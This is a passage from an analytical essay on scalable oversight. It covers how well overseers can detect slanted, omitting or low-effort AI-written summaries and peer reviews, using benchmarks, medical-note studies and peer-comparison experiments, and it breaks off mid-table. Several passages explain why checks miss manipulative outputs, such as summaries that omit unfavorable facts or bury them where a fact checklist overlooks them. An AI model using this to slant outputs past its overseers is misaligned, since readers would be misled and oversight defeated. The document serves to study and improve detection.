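An overseer who checks each summary against the full results will find every claim supported. The original abstract didn't give the number of deaths, so an overseer with only the abstract would accept the favorable summary and might reject the unfavorable one for making an unsupported claim.

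Counting how many of the five questions a summary answers reveals little, because no honest 30-word summary could answer them all in full. The question about the main measure exposes the favorable summary only if the overseer words it carefully. "How long did the disease take to progress?" would not expose the favorable summary, which gives both medians. The unfavorable summary is also selective, but it passes even with the better wording.

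The same-source test that Robertson and Koyejo used would flag neither summary, since each is clearly about the same trial as the peer. Checking for contradictions wouldn't help either, because there are none. Counting shared findings gives the favorable summary a slightly lower score, but a different honest peer might have mentioned the longer responses and reversed the result. With many peers, an overseer could see that nearly all report the main result and one summary doesn't. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) applies this idea to misinformation by comparing a news article with other coverage of the event.

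#### When the peers are slanted too

This only works if most of the peers are balanced. Yun and colleagues tested 22 models on 30 cancer trials whose abstracts overstated the benefits of the treatment, a practice known as spin. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract without spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length. All 22 models rated the treatments as more beneficial when they read the spun version, and the difference was larger than the 0.71 points (out of 10) found among human experts.

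The models also passed the spin on when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three of the 22 models rated the treatments using the rewritten versions, and their ratings averaged 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the model, when the original abstract was spun. Several summaries of a spun abstract may therefore share its slant, just as models can share a factual error.

Many models could spot spin when asked. Their average accuracy was 67%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 97%. But a spun abstract often includes the evidence that reveals its spin. The breast cancer abstract gives the P value of 0.43 and then concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective". The favorable summary omits the P value, so an overseer without the source would probably find its slant much harder to detect.

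An honest summarizer might leave out the same information as a manipulative one. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, models summarizing trial abstracts mostly mentioned statistical significance only in summaries of 100 words or more. Leaving it out of a 30-word summary is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, even though the omission misleads the reader just as badly.

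### Omissions and changes of emphasis in practice

Some of the best data on omissions come from medicine, where language models draft a doctor's notes from a transcript of the consultation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 such notes sentence by sentence. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

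| | Unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Number of sentences | 191 | 1,712 |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

There were nine times as many omissions as unsupported statements, and more than three times as many major ones. The published percentages show a ratio of only a little over two because omissions are measured as a share of transcript sentences and unsupported statements as a share of note sentences, and the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences. The count may exaggerate the difference somewhat, since one missing fact can take up several sentences of conversation.

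On 25 consultations, revising the prompt without changing the task cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major unsupported statements from 4 to 1. Among other things, the revised prompt told the model to include all important negative findings and always record whether the patient had drug allergies.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who used AI summaries of patients' charts also reported omitted information more often than invented information.

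#### Dropped qualifiers

A summarizer can also omit a few words that limit a claim, turning "the treatment helped most patients in this trial" into "the treatment helps patients". In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. They counted a summary's conclusion as broader than the original if it dropped a quantity, moved from the past to the present tense or turned a finding into a recommendation.

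DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Claude models overgeneralized least. Asking for accuracy raised the odds of a broad conclusion by about 90% compared with a simple request for a summary. Some of these changes may be harmless, since Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim. A strict check of each sentence could also catch them, because "patients" covers more people than "most patients in this trial".

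Compression doesn't explain the broad conclusions in the models' summaries. Experts had summarized 100 of the same articles for a medical newsletter, and their summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of containing one were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

#### Framing

Framing is the use of emphasis, omission or wording to favor one interpretation of the facts. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) measured framing changes in four small or older models' summaries of news interviews and product reviews. A classifier labeled each source and summary positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and complete reversals occurred in fewer than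 1% of the interviews for every model. Some apparent changes are probably classifier errors.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studied framing in 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of XSum articles. In one example, the human summary lists the kinds of meat that a study found in South African burgers and sausages, while the model's summary calls the matter a "growing scandal". Both could fit the facts. Many larger models framed stories more often than the human writers did, especially in political news, where about 53% of the human summaries were framed. These figures are approximate, because a jury of three models labeled the summaries, and experts saw framing in 16% of those it labeled neutral.

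In this dataset, framed summaries were longer on average than unframed ones, though the correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19). If compression encouraged framing, we would expect framed summaries to be shorter, although larger models may simply write longer summaries.

### Whether models notice missing text

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find missing text under very easy conditions. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave each model both versions, and asked it to list the missing lines. The F1 score combines the share of missing lines that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

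| Model or method | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing code (2026) | 98.6 | 100 | 44.7 | 81.1 |

The models detected added text much more easily than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code changes. The researchers suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which looks up relevant parts of a text, has nothing to look up where a line is missing. In support of this, marking each gap with a placeholder raised the average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run without reasoning, from 66.9 to 83.3.

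The table's last row comes from Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a collection of published scores. The model in that row is older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it scored almost perfectly on the poems and numbers by writing a program to compare the texts. Fu and colleagues had pointed out that a simple program could do this. Such a program doesn't help with summaries, because they leave out nearly every line of the source and the overseer has to decide which omissions matter.

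The benchmark also gives a reason to doubt that detection gets steadily worse with compression. In a variant with up to half the lines deleted (compression ratios from 1:1 to 2:1), models generally did better when more lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think longer gaps are easier because a model can recite several missing lines in a row.

#### Missing facts in medical notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied omissions that a text comparison can't find. They removed one fact from each of 293 medical notes, and added or altered one in 202 others. An LLM judge with access to the transcript then scored the notes. Depending on which of eight designs was used, the judge scored a note with an added or altered fact below the intact note in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For notes with a missing fact, the range was 50% to 63%,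 and guessing would give 50%.

A judge from another model family showed the same gap. More reasoning raised one judge's figure for missing facts from 57% to 67%, but it also made judges better at spotting added and altered facts, so the gap didn't close. People may not have this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors in drafted messages to patients, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

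*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) similarly found that general models for text and images often missed misleading omissions in news previews. Models that reasoned first caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

### Deciding in advance what matters

An overseer can avoid much of this difficulty by listing the important facts or questions before reading the summary. The overseer can then ask specific questions, such as whether the note records the penicillin allergy, instead of asking whether anything is missing. The list supplies part of the missing ground truth by specifying which facts belong in the summary.

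Choosing five facts from 50 takes 21 bits if all selections are equally likely. A list that requires three particular facts leaves 1,081 possible selections, or about 10 bits, so it determines roughly half of the choice. The writer can still slant the summary through the choice of the other two facts.

Fox and colleagues built a checker along these lines. One model lists about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note, another grades their importance, and a third checks whether each fact is in the note. The checker flags a note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. A model given a single prompt to list the facts and then check the note for them caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both are large improvements, but they still miss most of the notes with omissions.

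How the overseer uses the answers matters as much as the list. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so a single missing allergy hardly changes an average. On a smaller set of notes, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while flagging notes whose average fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% at the same false alarm rate.

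#### Who writes the list

Clinical trials are a favorable case because researchers normally name the main measure before they know the result, so an overseer can require every summary to report that measure. News has no such convention. A general checklist for news might cover what happened, when and at what cost, but it wouldn't include corrosion in two piers.

A model can read the article and write the list, but models disagree about which details are important. When two models graded the same medical details, their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance. With written guidelines, another pair of models reached 0.66. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* found that models' choices of content matched experts' ratings of importance only weakly. A model's answers when asked directly what was important also didn't predict what it would include in its own summaries.

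#### What a list misses

Checking an output against a list of facts doesn't help detect false additions, since an invented finding leaves all the listed facts in place. When Fox and colleagues scored notes by the share of listed facts they contained, notes with an added or altered fact scored below the intact version in only 66% of pairs. An overseer therefore needs to check that the source supports what the output says, as well as that the output includes the listed facts.

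A list of facts also doesn't show how prominently a summary presents them. In 57 of the notes with an omission, the main statement of a fact was gone but the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere, usually under another heading. The checker flagged none of these. That may be reasonable, because a careful reader could still find the fact. But a summarizer who knew the list could put unwelcome facts where few people would look.

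Real notes are also less complete than the test notes. On 261 notes from commercial products, the checker's false alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4%, and the single prompt's rose from 6.2% to 44.2%. Some of these alarms may be correct, since the human-verified labels can miss omissions too. But an overseer would have to set new cut-offs for each kind of document.

The length of the summary also limits how many facts the list can require. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes for missing facts of medium importance, they caught 59.0% of omissions but wrongly flagged 35.7% of the intact notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. A three-bullet news summary leaves out far more than a medical note does, so an overseer could hardly require more than three or four facts without rejecting honest summaries.

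## Peer review: why detection failed on the most compressed task

A peer reviewer has as much freedom as a summarizer in choosing what to mention, and also adds opinions that the paper doesn't contain. Of the ten datasets Robertson and Koyejo tested, the ICLR reviews have the highest listed compression ratio, 20.2:1, and the weakest detection. The same-source test reached a d of only 1.82, and the AUCs of all three peer comparisons were near or below chance. The right-hand side of the inverted U falls only because of this dataset, so it matters why detection failed here.

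### Too noisy or too easy?

Robertson and Koyejo think heavily compressed outputs become "too noisy to distinguish strategies". If that were the problem, the same-source test should often fail to match honest reviews of the same paper, and those reviews should get low raw scores. If the test were saturated instead, nearly all reviews should score high, including the bad ones.

The raw scores look much more like saturation. The table compares them with scores for CNN/Daily Mail summaries from the paper's first version. The highest possible score is 1.

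| Writer | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | ICLR reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.702 | 0.901 |
| Low-effort | 0.386 | 0.894 |
| Altered facts or results | 0.371 | 0.893 |
| Misdescribed method | – | 0.758 |
| Human | 0.636 | 0.818 |

The faithful summarizer scores 0.316 higher than the low-effort one, but the faithful reviewer scores only 0.007 higher than the low-effort reviewer. If the score is TPR + TNR − 1, a value of 0.90 means the critic's success rates on real and shuffled pairs average 95%, which would not be possible if the reviews had little in common.

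Detection failed because the template had the model begin each review with a summary of the paper's contributions, methodology and findings. The critic's prompt lists shared details, entities and topics as evidence of a common source, so one paragraph that names the method and the datasets will usually be enough to indicate one. Reviewers who alter the results or take very brief notes leave those names in place. The reviewer who misdescribes the method changes much of what identifies the paper, and this is the only degraded review in the table with a clearly lower score.

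The comparison with summaries is imperfect because the low-effort summarizer had to write something generic, while the low-effort reviewer had to take notes of two or three sentences per section, which can still be specific. A review that would fit any machine-learning paper should score much lower than 0.89, as a vague news summary does. The comparison is also limited because Robertson and Koyejo published raw scores for only some of the 29 writers.

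Low scores from a few such writers could account for the d of 1.82. An average gap of only 0.02 between good-faith and degraded reviews would give this d if the gap's standard deviation across papers were 0.011.

### One human among 28 machine-written reviews

The human reviews count as faithful in the experiment, but they scored 0.818, lower than the low-effort reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the other reviews from one template, so none of them was written in a similar way to the human reviews.

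This could also explain the AUCs below 0.5. Three of the six faithful pairs that the AUC uses include the human, compared with only 13 of the 52 mixed pairs (one faithful and one degraded writer). Any method that scores human writing low will therefore lower the scores of half the faithful pairs but only a quarter of the mixed ones.

Suppose a method can't tell good reviews from bad ones at all, but always gives pairs with a human review a lower score than pairs without one. A faithful pair without the human meets a mixed pair with the human in 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of comparisons, and wins all of them. In half of all comparisons, either both pairs include the human or neither does, and the faithful pair wins half of those. It loses the rest. The result is

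AUC = 1/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.375.

GPPM's AUC of 0.417 lies between this value and chance, so it may reflect low scores for human prose more than any tendency to score bad reviews higher. GPPM is especially likely to score human prose low because it penalizes long or unusual text. The calculation assumes that the AUC analysis included the human reviews. Recalculating the AUC without them would show how much they affect it.

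Robertson and Koyejo describe AUCs below 0.5 as "systematic inversion" rather than noise. That is fair if the AUCs are too far below 0.5 to be due to chance, since pure noise would give about 0.5. But it fits poorly with their view that detection fails on reviews because of noise.

### Earlier tests with human reviews

Human reviews test the noise explanation better because human reviewers work independently. Lu and colleagues used 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2020. In 500 trials, they scored a human review with GPPM, replaced it with something worse, and scored the replacement against the same peer review. They did this with the full text and again after a language model had rewritten the reviews in a standard style and removed the paper summaries.

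The table converts their results to d, the average drop in score divided by its standard deviation.

| Replacement for the human review | Full text | Summaries and style removed |
|---|---|---|
| A review of a different paper | 1.75 | 1.01 |
| The same review without every other sentence | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| The same review without every other judgment | – | 0.84 |
| A review by GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
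| A review by GPT-4 | −0.02 | 0.14 |

Even without the summaries, a genuine review outscored a review of another paper 85% of the time. Numerical ratings alone gave a d of only 0.34 on the same task. Independent reviewers evidently agree on much besides the rating, which suggests that reviews are not mostly noise.

Removing the summaries made reviews of the wrong paper harder to spot but model-written reviews easier to spot. With the full text, GPPM couldn't distinguish GPT-4's reviews from human ones (p = 0.64). Lu and colleagues suspect that a plausible summary of the paper was enough to earn GPT-4 a good score. With the full text, adding the paper's abstract to the prompt raised d for GPT-4's reviews from −0.02 to 0.55.

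GPPM can't saturate in quite the way the same-source test does, but it has a similar problem. The reviews share so much information about the paper's content that it obscures what they share about its quality. The last two rows also assume that a human review is better than one by GPT-4. This was reasonable in 2024, but researchers would have to check it again for current models.

#### Reviews written from the abstract

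*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) tested related scores on ICLR reviews from 2023, the same year as in the ten-dataset experiment. GEM is the log-probability score, calculated after a model standardizes the reviews' style. GEM-S adds the abstract to the prompt. For comparison, GPT-4o also rated the reviews directly as an "examiner".

The researchers took one human review for each of 300 papers, degraded it in three ways, and measured the change in its score in standard deviations. A negative number means the method scored the degraded review lower than the original.

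| Degraded review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Gaps then filled in by GPT-4o | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| New review written from the abstract alone | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |

The examiner was best at detecting deleted sentences, but it gave higher scores to reviews by a model that was given only the abstract. It also gave slightly higher scores after another model rephrased a review or the researchers added meaningless sentences. GEM and GEM-S showed no significant increase in either case.

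Without the standardized style, GEM didn't penalize the abstract-only reviews (+0.02). This number may be unreliable, because the paper lists the same three values for this version's response to degradations and to harmless edits, which looks like a copying error.

One of the low-effort reviewers in the ten-dataset experiment took notes only on the abstract, introduction and conclusion, which is close to writing from the abstract. The fault is therefore detectable in reviews for the same conference, but detection is far from reliable for a single review. If scores are normally distributed, a drop of 0.57 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66. None of these values are directly comparable to the 1.82 from the same-source test, which averages over many writers for each paper.

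Xu and colleagues also compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The correlation was 0.30 for the version without standardized style, 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. Scores that discounted more of the superficial overlap tracked the grades better. The GPT-4o examiner had a slightly higher correlation, 0.54.

### What a reviewer adds

A 400-word review of an 8,000-word paper has a compression ratio of 20:1 only if we count the whole review as a shortened version of the paper. If half the review is summary and half is criticism, the summary compresses the paper 40:1. The criticism isn't a compression of the paper, because a remark such as "the baselines are out of date" depends on what the reviewer knows about other work.

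Having the paper therefore helps an overseer judge a review less than having the article helps with a news summary. The paper shows which baselines it uses, but not whether better ones exist. The judge with access to the paper had a d of 0.26 on reviews, compared with 3.39 on XSum. Saturation of the same-source test can't explain this result, since the judge was answering a different question.

Xu and colleagues found a way to separate the two kinds of content. They had various models write reviews and scored them against human ones. Several large models outscored the human reviewers on GEM, and on GEM-S with the abstract in the prompt. When the prompt also included a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the authors acknowledged, the human reviewers scored highest, probably because models repeat limitations that the authors have already admitted and human reviewers don't. The papers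 and reviews were the same each time, so the ranking of humans and models depended on how much of the paper's own content the score discounted.

#### Slanted reviews in the good-faith group

The judge may also have done badly because the labels are so debatable. In summarization, a style writer usually changes the tone, for instance by writing poetically. In peer review, most style writers change the substance:

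- One makes constant, unfair comparisons with other work.
- One demands unreasonable extensions to the study.
- One praises the paper excessively and glosses over its limitations.
- One concentrates disproportionately on its weaknesses.

All four are labeled good faith. Reviewers who judge mainly by benchmark results and reviewers who are condescending are labeled manipulative. Of the 12 style writers, only the one who writes a "balanced critique" is described without some excess or slant. A judge that sensibly marked down unfair reviews would often be wrong according to these labels.

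The way the model wrote the reviews probably also made low effort harder to see. It had to turn each set of notes, however thin, into a review with seven headings and a professional tone. That may have made careless reviews look much like careful ones, and a judge without the paper had little else to evaluate.

#### Long outputs at a high ratio

The experiment allowed reviews of up to 2,000 tokens, compared with 150 for CNN/Daily Mail summaries. In the earlier model, where writers choose facts at random, the chance that two honest outputs share at least one fact rises quickly with length, even when the compression ratio stays at 20:1.

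| Facts in the source | Facts in each output | Chance of sharing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 41% |
| 800 | 40 | 88% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 99.5% |

For the longest outputs, a critic that looks for any shared fact would match nearly every honest pair. Real reviews should reach that point at shorter lengths, because they all summarize the same main contributions. The compression ratio doesn't show when this happens. The 20.2:1 figure also may not be the ratio for the reviews GPT-4o-mini wrote, since the ratios listed for the summarization datasets describe the human references.

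### Careless reviews by newer models

Researchers have recently focused more on whether a model wrote a review than on whether anyone took care over it. General detectors of AI text can be very poor at identifying AI-written reviews. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) compares earlier studies, including one on biomedical reviews in which detectors classified 82.8% of AI reviews as human-written. In another study, estimating the share of AI-written text in a large collection worked better than classifying individual reviews.

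Some newer detectors analyze a review's content. *CoCoNUTS* (2025) describes one designed to ignore style, which a reviewer can change by having a model polish the text. The paper cites several studies in which AI reviews were superficial and offered few suggestions that authors could act on.

In *PeerReveal*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) present a detector meant to distinguish reviews generated entirely by AI from human judgments that AI has only reworded. It compares a review's claims with those in AI-generated reviews of the same paper. They tested it on 5,430 reviews from machine learning, the life sciences and the social sciences. Training it against a generator that learned to write more challenging reviews raised its F1 score, averaged over the categories, from 70.5% to 82.4%.

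In the ten-dataset experiment, peer comparison gave a review a high score for resembling 28 AI-written ones. Li and colleagues use the comparison for the opposite purpose, since a close resemblance to AI reviews could be a sign that no human judgment went into the review. Xu and colleagues warned in 2024 that if all the reviewers submit text from GPT-4o, a score based on shared information may unfairly rank GPT-4o highest. The human reviews that scored below the low-effort ones seem to be an example of this bias.

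Whether a person or a model wrote a review is only a rough guide to the effort behind it, because a person can skim a paper and a model can examine it closely. The 2026 AI review pilot at the AAAI conference came closer to checking quality. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a second model checked the AI-written reviews for problems without seeing the papers or the original prompts. A model in that position could detect that a review contradicts itself, but it would have trouble detecting a misreported result. The pilot's team also checked the 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews for invented references, which an overseer can find without reading the paper.

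### The case for blaming compression

The ICLR result is good evidence that an overseer shouldn't look for bad reviews by asking whether two reviews concern the same paper, at least when every review begins by summarizing the paper. It only weakly supports the claim that a 20:1 compression ratio defeats detection, because GPPM's d ranged from −0.02 to 1.75 on human reviews for the same conference, which presumably had similar ratios. The value depended on the fault and on whether the reviews still included their summaries.

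Noise could still be a problem in a different setting. The experiment used one model with one template, which probably made the reviews more alike than those of 29 independent people would be. Reviews from people with different specialties might have so little in common that even a careful overseer would have trouble comparing them.

One direct test would be to delete the opening summaries from the existing reviews and rerun the same-source test. If saturation is the main problem, the faithful and low-effort scores should move apart. If the judgments are too noisy to compare, both scores should fall and stay close together. To test compression itself, the same writers could summarize the same papers in 400 words without evaluating them. Good detection on those summaries would show that detection failed because of the reviewing task, not the compression ratio.

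## Measures that may predict detection better than the length ratio

The length ratio's one real advantage is that an evaluator can estimate it before collecting any outputs. Any replacement would have to predict detection well enough to be worth the extra work. It would also have to work without outputs labeled good or bad, because an evaluator with labels can measure detection directly.

### Effective rank

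Robertson and Koyejo tried one alternative themselves. The effective rank estimates how many independent patterns there are in a group of writers' outputs. It starts from a table of how strongly each writer agrees with every other, such as this one for four writers:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

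The formula is

effective rank = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the table's eigenvalues, which measure the strength of each pattern. In a symmetric table like this one, the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries. The effective rank is therefore 4² / (4 × 1² + 4 × 0.6²) = 16/5.44 = 2.9. If all four writers agreed perfectly, it would be 1, and if no two agreed at all, it would be 4.

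Robertson and Koyejo report that the same-source test works best at about three effective dimensions. They call this the strongest fit in their analysis, but a quadratic curve in the effective rank gives an R² of 0.677 for that test, barely above the compression ratio's 0.674. The ratio fits GPPM better than either of these fits, with an R² of 0.684. They also turned to the effective rank only after the linear prediction had failed. They plot the ranks without listing them, so it is hard to compare the effective rank with the three task averages, which had an R² of 0.95.

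An effective rank near 3 doesn't guarantee that an overseer can detect degraded writers. In the table, A and B might be faithful while C and D share an invented story, or each pair might contain one faithful writer and one degraded one. The effective rank is 2.9 in both cases. Thirty writers who all agree with one another at 0.56 also have an effective rank of 3, but their scores don't distinguish any writer from the rest.

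The peak in the middle may also result partly from how the measures are calculated. If the agreement table comes from the same-source scores, then the effective rank and Cohen's d are two summaries of the same numbers. A saturated critic gives nearly every pair a high score, which lowers both the rank and d. A critic that scores every pair of outputs as having nothing in common raises the rank but also lowers d. So d would be highest at an intermediate rank.

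Even the number 3 depends on how "effective rank" is defined. ngc-learn's *Source code for ngclearn.utils.analysis.effective_dim*, from a software library for neural simulations, calls the formula above the participation ratio. It uses "effective rank" for a measure based on entropy, which gives 3.3 for the same table. Robertson and Koyejo also use the term "stable rank", which usually means the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the largest squared eigenvalue, and this gives 2.1.

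The effective rank also takes a lot of work to measure. With thirty writers, it requires 870 comparisons per source (counting each pair in both directions), as many as the detection experiment.

### Bits about the source

Since an overseer checks what an output conveys about its source, the amount of information it carries should matter more than its length. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* has a practical way to estimate this. A model summarizes each of N documents. A language model then calculates how probable each summary z would be if its writer had started from the right document x, and how probable it would be on average across all N documents x′. The estimate is the average of

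log p(z | x) − log (average of p(z | x′)).

Suppose there are four documents, and a summary is eight times as probable given its own document as given any of the other three. In units of the lower probability, the average over the four documents is (8 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.75, so the summary carries log₂(8/2.75) ≈ 1.5 bits of information about its document. A vague summary that is equally probable given all four carries 0 bits.

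On FinanceBench, asking Llama models for summaries of three sentences rather than six or nine barely changed the estimated information or the accuracy of answers based on the summaries. Qwen models gave the same result on LongHealth, a set of fictional patient records, so the result doesn't depend on one family of models.

A ceiling on the estimate may partly explain this. The estimate can't exceed log N, which is only 4.3 bits for the 20 documents used here, and three sentences that identify the patient could be enough to reach it. The estimates for the largest Qwen and Gemma models were close to the ceiling on LongHealth. But accuracy has no such ceiling, and it stayed flat too. A more serious limitation is that each summary only had to help answer one particular question. Three sentences can easily hold everything relevant to a patient's first diagnosis, but not everything important in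 the whole record.

Comparing models of different sizes also shows that shorter summaries can contain more information. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote summaries 4.6 times shorter than those of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, but with 5.5 times as much information per token. By those figures, the shorter summaries contained about 20% more information in total, even though they would be 4.6 times more compressed by the length ratio.

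A summary with more information doesn't necessarily have fewer errors. One summary dated a patient's first diagnosis of heart disease to October 1995, although the records include a heart attack in 1989. The summary includes the patient's name and describes a kidney biopsy, so a model could easily match it to the right records, and its estimated information would probably be high. Wrong answers like this made up 36% of the summarizers' errors.

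An evaluator could make the estimate more sensitive by choosing documents that are harder to tell apart. For the bridge article, these might be 20 copies with different votes, dates and costs. A summary would then score well only if it kept those details, and a summary with the wrong vote would match the wrong copy.

The method requires the sources and a model that provides token probabilities. Changing that model shifts all the estimates by a roughly constant amount, so only estimates from the same model are comparable. There is good evidence that the estimate predicts how useful a summary is. On a set of web pages, it had a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, which measures how surprising the right answers are to a model that has read the summary. No one seems to have tested whether the estimate predicts how well overseers detect bad summaries.

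### Coverage of names, numbers and negations

A total in bits doesn't show which facts an output keeps. An evaluator can measure this separately for each kind of fact, such as names, numbers and negations. The simplest measure is the share kept. If 500 articles mention a sum of money and 400 of their summaries do too, the share is 80%. The version from information theory is

coverage ratio = I(X; Y) / H(X),

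where X is whether an article contains that kind of fact, Y is whether its summary does, and H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits. If another 500 articles mention no money and neither do their summaries, H(X) is 1 bit. The summaries carry 0.61 bits about X, so the coverage ratio is 0.61.

Comparing coverage ratios across different kinds of fact can be misleading. Suppose 980 of 1,000 articles name a person, and the summaries drop the names for only ten of those 980. The coverage ratio falls from 1 to 0.81, even though the summaries keep 99% of the names, because nearly every article names someone and so there is little uncertainty to begin with. The plain share of facts kept is easier to interpret.

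Neither measure detects a changed value. If a summary gives the cost of the bridge repairs as $21 million instead of $12 million, it still mentions a sum of money. A useful check would therefore also compare the summary's values with the article's. A program can do this easily for numbers, but negations are harder because "the council did not reject the plan" and "the council approved the plan" can mean the same thing.

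Coverage could be a good predictor of detection for an overseer who has only other summaries. In the model where writers choose facts at random, a single peer at 20:1 has a 5% chance of mentioning the vote and so exposing a false count. But if 60% of real summaries of that length mention the vote, three independent peers have a 1 − 0.4³ = 94% chance of exposing a false count. If only 5% mention the length of the detour, three peers have a 14% chance of exposing a false distance. The compression ratio is the same for both facts, so it can't predict this difference.

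To measure coverage, an evaluator needs the sources and a set of honest outputs, but simple programs can do much of the counting. This use of coverage is untested. For slanted summaries whose facts are all true, it would help only by showing which facts most honest writers include.

### The difficulty of each source

The measures so far describe a whole task or dataset, but some articles may be harder to oversee than others. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* estimates a difficulty for each source with item-response theory, which test designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. It models the same-source score of writer i on source j as

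s_ij = θ_i − b_j,

where θ is the writer's ability and b the source's difficulty. Consider these scores:

| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful writer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Degraded writer | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The abilities are 0.4 and 0.1, and the difficulties are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. Article 3 is the hardest because both writers score lowest on it. But the faithful writer scores 0.3 higher on every article, so an overseer who compares the two writers would do equally well on all three. If this model held exactly, difficulty would not predict detection.

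The model holds only approximately, and how it fails matters for detection. The paper measures how much the gap between two writers changes from one source to another. The median change was 0.13 for PubMed, 0.15 for Opus Books and 0.08 for the ICLR reviews, and one change in twenty was about 0.5 or more. Some of this change is noise, and because the writers were paired at random, many pairs had two equally good or equally bad writers. Still, the gap may be reliably wider on some sources than on others.

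Test designers have a number for this, called discrimination. The model becomes

s_ij = a_j θ_i − b_j,

and the gap between two writers on source j is a_j times the difference in their abilities. Discrimination would be a better candidate than difficulty for predicting detection, but the paper doesn't estimate it. It does test a more flexible model that allows the gap to vary. That model's typical error on unseen scores was 0.196, against 0.121 for the simple one, perhaps because it fitted noise.

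Difficulty also depends on which model is the critic. When Llama3-70b replaced GPT-4o-mini as the critic on 100 PubMed articles, the difficulties measured with the two critics had a correlation of 0.687, lower than the 0.872 for the ranking of writers. The paper's appendix adds some uncertainty because it describes the writers as models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but the data came from Robertson and Koyejo's experiment, where GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly everything.

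The simple model needs only a third of the comparisons. Using only that third on PubMed raised its typical error from 0.111 to 0.117. The paper doesn't compare difficulty with compression, but the existing data would allow a rough test. One could calculate each article's actual compression ratio and the gap between its good-faith and degraded summaries, then check whether the two are related within a single dataset. Long articles also differ from short ones in other ways, so a clear answer requires a new experiment.

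### An experiment to separate the explanations

The main requirement is to change only the length of the output. Several models from different developers could each summarize the same 1,000-word articles in 500, 100 and 50 words, for compression ratios of 2:1, 10:1 and 20:1. Because models often write more than asked, the experimenters should discard any summary that misses its target length by more than 10%.

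Researchers would then edit copies of the faithful summaries instead of prompting a model to write badly. They might replace half the facts with inventions in one copy, change a single number in another, and replace specific details with generalities in a third. The edits should keep the length the same. They should include both the invented facts and the single changed number, because one wrong number is a much larger part of a 50-word summary than of a 500-word one.

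Each overseer would get either the article or one honest summary of the same length by another writer. Half the overseers would answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the two texts concern the same events. The other half would give a grade, such as the share of the output's details that the other text supports. With the three lengths, this makes twelve cells. The table gives the detection each explanation predicts at 2:1, 10:1 and 20:1, in that order, for summaries with half their facts invented.

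| What the overseer has | Steady decline | Too little or too much variety | Saturated question | Task type alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest summary, yes or no | High, medium, low | Low, high, low | Low, high, medium | Same at all three |
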